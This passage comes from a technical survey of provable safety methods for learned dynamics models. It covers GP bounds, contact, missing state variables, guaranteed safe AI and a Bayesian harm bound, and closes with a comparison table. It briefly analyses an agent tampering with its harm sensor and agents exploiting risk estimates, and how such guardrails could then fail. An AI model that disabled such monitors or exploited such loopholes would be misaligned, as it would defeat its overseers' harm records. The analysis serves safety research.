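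Vignola and colleagues note that squared exponential kernels meet this condition, and that Matérn kernels meet it if they are smooth enough. A growth rate that Vakili and colleagues proved in 2021 shows how smooth. Up to logarithms, γ for a Matérn kernel grows no faster than

N^(d/(2ν + d)),

where d is the number of inputs (state coordinates plus controls) and ν is the kernel's smoothness. At this rate, γ³ grows more slowly than N only if 3d < 2ν + d, which means ν > d. HalfCheetah has 23 inputs, so ν must be above 23. Common choices are 3/2 and 5/2, which are too low even for a pendulum with its three inputs.

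Barely meeting the condition isn't enough in practice. For a cart and pole, which has five inputs, halving the allowed shortfall in the final policy's reward multiplies the proof's limit on the number of episodes by about 130,000 when ν = 6 and by 32 when ν = 10.

A large γ also loosens the error bound in the safety check, because β contains √(2γ). With ν = 5/2 and a million measurements, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is about 19 for three input dimensions and about 410 for 23. These are worst cases, and β can be much smaller for a robot that repeats one gait, because it visits only a thin loop of its state space. Engineers can also make γ depend on fewer dimensions by giving the kernel only a few features of the state, but they have to know that nothing else about the state matters.

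The sampling theorem of Vignola and colleagues becomes impractical even faster. In the most favourable case, it needs roughly 13,700 samples for four coordinates and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 17. Their neural version used five networks on simulated tasks that included a humanoid and a quadruped. It kept the cost within the budget in every episode, over 25 runs per task, while a similar method that ignored uncertainty in its constraints exceeded the budget on some tasks. The data for the initial models came from a policy that may have been unsafe, so the test shows safe improvement after someone has accepted the risk of collecting that data.

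### Contact

If ν is above 23, every function in the kernel's RKHS has at least 23 continuous derivatives. Contact with the ground violates this. Suppose that a foot falls at speed v from height h, and that the ground pushes back like a spring, with an acceleration of c for each metre of compression. Over a short time step of length Δ, the ground changes the foot's speed by about

½ c v (Δ − h/v)² if h is below vΔ, and by 0 otherwise.

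At h = vΔ, where the foot only just reaches the ground, this function and its slope are continuous, but its second derivative jumps from c/v to 0. Its norm is therefore infinite, and no value of B is valid. Stiffer ground makes the change more abrupt, until it resembles the jump in a bouncing ball's velocity.

Engineers can include contact in the physics model and let the GP learn only the remaining difference, or fit one model for the foot in the air and another for the foot on the ground. Both approaches require knowing exactly where contact begins. If the floor is a centimetre higher than the physics model assumes, the difference the GP must learn contains the same jump in the second derivative. Contact therefore makes the smoothness assumption false, however much data the GP is given.

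### Variables missing from the state

An error bound covers every value of the state, but the state contains only the variables that engineers included. Suppose a car's model takes speed and brake pressure as inputs, and the driver attaches an unbraked trailer as heavy as the car. Full braking now removes 2 m/s every half second instead of 4. The model's σ doesn't rise, because both inputs are familiar, and the bound may still be 0.06 m/s. A new situation raises a GP's uncertainty only if it changes one of the model's inputs.

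A monitor that compares each prediction with the next measurement would detect the trailer after half a second of braking. A car that starts braking at 10 m/s has travelled 4.5 metres by then and needs 8 more to stop, so no fallback can keep it from hitting a wall 7 metres from where it began braking. If the driver had braked gently a kilometre earlier, the monitor would have detected the trailer in time.

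Safety guarantees from proofs about software can also fail when the proofs leave out relevant variables. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Omissions are harder to find when the state is learned, because nobody has written down what the state contains. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action. A model trained mainly to predict reward may merge the two. In their example, a robot's internal state loses the position of an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety.

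### People who respond to the controller

The theorems treat the dynamics f as a fixed function, and for a car in traffic, f includes how other drivers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an automated car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, those miles may no longer be evidence of how safe the next million will be.

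Engineers can allow for worn brakes by bounding how far the dynamics f have drifted. A similar bound for people would have to cover how fast they learn and how they react to a policy they haven't encountered yet. Zidan and colleagues list reflexivity, the effect of predictions on the behaviour they predict, among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in business and finance.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose to use a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction, and to require the system to be safe under every behaviour in the set. Suppose a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. A pedestrian standing a metre from a car's path could then step into it within half a second. A car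 that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 4 m/s or less, so it would have to drive that slowly on every street with a pavement.

The set has to be wide enough to contain what people will do and narrow enough to let the car drive. The speed limit in the example is easy to defend because it comes from human walking speed, although someone running would exceed it. Justifying a narrower set would require evidence about how people behave around this car, so the engineers would again face the problem that this behaviour changes.

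### Harms that the constraint does not name

A safety proof covers only the constraint someone wrote down. If the constraint is to stop before the wall, a car satisfies it even if it brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it. In the race-car experiment, Vignola and colleagues measured the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so wear on the motor would not have counted.

Broader constraints are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and that engineers often replace it with something measurable. The substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations, but it can stop doing so once a planner optimises against it, an effect known as *Goodhart's law*. A stronger planner therefore needs a more accurate constraint, for the same reason it needs a more accurate dynamics model.

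### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to base the safety of advanced AI systems on the kind of argument used for the braking car. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a *world model* of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

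"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Trained black-box simulators, which include most latent and video models, rank near the bottom. Causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

The proof is relative to the model, so the model's own uncertainty has to enter the guarantee. In their simplest example, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least

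(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step has an independent error probability of ε = 0.001, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 37%. A system that makes two decisions a second makes 63 million in a year, so a 99% chance of a year without an error requires ε to be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Confirming that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of error-free operation. A uniform error bound avoids this compounding because its failure probability δ covers the whole run.

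The formula also requires a strong kind of calibration, in which the limit ε holds at each step, given that the model has been right so far, in whatever situations the policy brings about. An average error rate of ε on test data isn't enough once a planner can exploit the model.

The main objection to the programme is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, for instance because its dynamics are chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Their reply holds if the stated uncertainty is right, but establishing that for a learned model requires assumptions, such as a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, that nobody knows how to verify in a rich environment.

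They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is their most interesting argument, but it proves less than they need, because a planner only has to predict one course of events well enough to steer it, and correcting errors along the way makes that easier. A safety guarantee has to cover every course of events that the system might cause.

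Their last reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to audit, which is an advantage over testing alone, but they can still be false.

The programme looks most feasible where people designed the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with systems such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens, or machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The relevant dynamics there are mostly discrete and known from the design, so little depends on a learned model. For driving, they propose a full specification for the situations the model covers and a smaller one for everything else. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over when they fail. Uncertainty estimates are then used to decide when to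 switch controllers, which is less demanding than using them in a proof, but the monitor has to react before harm occurs.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics of one possible verifier in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their world model is a finite or countable list of *theories*. Each theory assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action, and has a prior weight that Bayes' rule updates as data arrive.

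Suppose the list contains the correct theory, but we don't know which one it is. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can fail if the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe but may forbid nearly everything. The bound uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

The method ranks theories by current weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory remains plausible at all times. The true probability of harm from any action is then at most the highest probability that any plausible theory gives. The proof is similar to the betting argument behind the GP bound. The inverse of the true theory's weight never grows on average, so the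 probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

Suppose that the theories are "dry", "wet" and "icy", with equal prior weights, and that their weights after some drives are 90%, 9% and 1%. For one braking point, the theories predict a 0.1%, 5% and 90% chance of hitting the wall, respectively. The weighted average is 1.4%. With α = 0.05, the icy theory is excluded and the bound is 5%. But a guarantee with δ = 0.01 requires α below 0.0033, so the icy theory stays, the bound is 90%, and the car has to brake earlier.

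This bound requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, that the user knows a lower limit on that weight, and that the weights are computed correctly. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or independent data, and the theories don't have to describe a fully observed state. A theory may include hidden trailers or drivers who learn.

If the true theory is not among the candidates, then in the simplest setting, where the data are independent, the weights concentrate on the theories that are closest to the truth on average. The bound then applies to the harm those theories predict. If 1% of a road is icy, the closest theory might treat the whole road as nearly dry.

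The prior also has to rule out far-fetched dangers. Suppose that a theory's prior weight halves with every bit needed to write it down, and that the truth takes 1,000 bits. The truth's weight is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the list must include almost every theory that the data haven't firmly contradicted. A little data is enough to contradict a theory that predicts different observations. About 600 readings, each ten times as likely under the truth as under the rival, would remove even a very simple rival.

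But a theory could agree with the truth everywhere except at one untried spot, where it predicts a crash. Data collected elsewhere would not count against it, and specifying the spot takes only a few dozen extra bits, far too few to drop the theory from the list. The guardrail would therefore forbid braking at any untried spot, as in the invisible ice example. Only a prior that gives such theories almost no weight can exclude them. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

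One test of the bound used a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, and one with α close to 1 let the agent die often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. With δ = 0.01, the theorem requires α to be below 10⁻⁵, a range in which the guardrail rejects almost every action.

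For larger values of α, the bound exceeded the true probability of harm much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, the bound was usually too low. As with average calibration, the errors were concentrated among dangerous actions, where they matter most.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory describes when collisions happen and another describes when the sensor reports them. While the sensor works, they make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. With α small enough, both stay on the list until the sensor first fails. If the first theory counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but if an attempt succeeds, the data would then favour the wrong theory.

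Computing the weights exactly is impossible for realistic lists of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them, and ask how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. At scale, the bound would therefore depend on a neural network's uncertainty estimates while a planner optimizes against them, which is the situation the bound was meant to make safe.

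### The methods compared

The table lists each method's theoretical guarantee and the largest system its proponents tried it on. The experiments often departed from the theory.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a user check them? | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov grid with a GP (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | The system never leaves the certified region, with probability 1 − δ | Norm bound, Lipschitz constants, safe initial policy, deterministic dynamics | The norm bound, no; the initial policy, partly | Simulated pendulum, with β fixed at 2 |
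| Planning with a way back (Koller and colleagues) | Constraints hold at every step, with probability 1 − δ | Norm bound, Lipschitz constants, safe region, backup controller | The norm bound, no; the backup controller, partly | Simulated pendulum, with β fixed at 2 |
| Sampled dynamics with a GP (Vignola and colleagues) | Expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with probability 1 − 2δ | Norm bound, Gaussian noise, safe initial policy, enough samples | The norm bound, no; the noise, partly | Simulated cart and pole, with 30 samples |
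| Sampled dynamics with an ensemble (Vignola and colleagues) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Simulated humanoid; real race car |
| Lipschitz bound on a network's error (Knuth and colleagues) | The system stays near its plan, with probability of about 93% | Lipschitz constants estimated from samples, exact measurements, as many controls as coordinates | Samples give only lower limits on the constants | Simulated arm with 7 joints |
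| UPSi, an ensemble filter (Frauenknecht and colleagues) | Reachable sets contain the true state, once the noise limits are added in full | No bias and no understated noise where the networks agree | Only at a few states that engineers can repeat | Simulated drone with 12 coordinates, simplified filter |
| Certified Bayesian network (Wicker and colleagues) | A lower bound on the model's own probability of success | The posterior describes the real system | No | Simulated car with 25 coordinates, one step ahead |
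| Evidential safety critic (Shithil and Liu) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Real arm plugging in a USB connector |
| Conformal regions with policy updates (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Each new policy is safe with probability 1 − α per run | Independent runs, a limit on how strongly other agents react | The runs, largely; the reaction limit, no | Simulated quadcopter among five others |
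| Latent filter UNISafe (Seo and colleagues) | Few false alarms on familiar recordings, no limit on failures | New recordings resemble the held-out ones | Partly | Real arm playing Jenga |
| Bayesian harm bound (Bengio and colleagues) | A limit on the harm probability of every action, with probability 1 − δ | The true theory is on the list with a known minimum weight, exact posterior | No | Game with ten actions |
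| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | A proof relative to the world model | A valid world model, a specification that names the relevant harms | Partly, in environments that people designed | None; it is a proposal |
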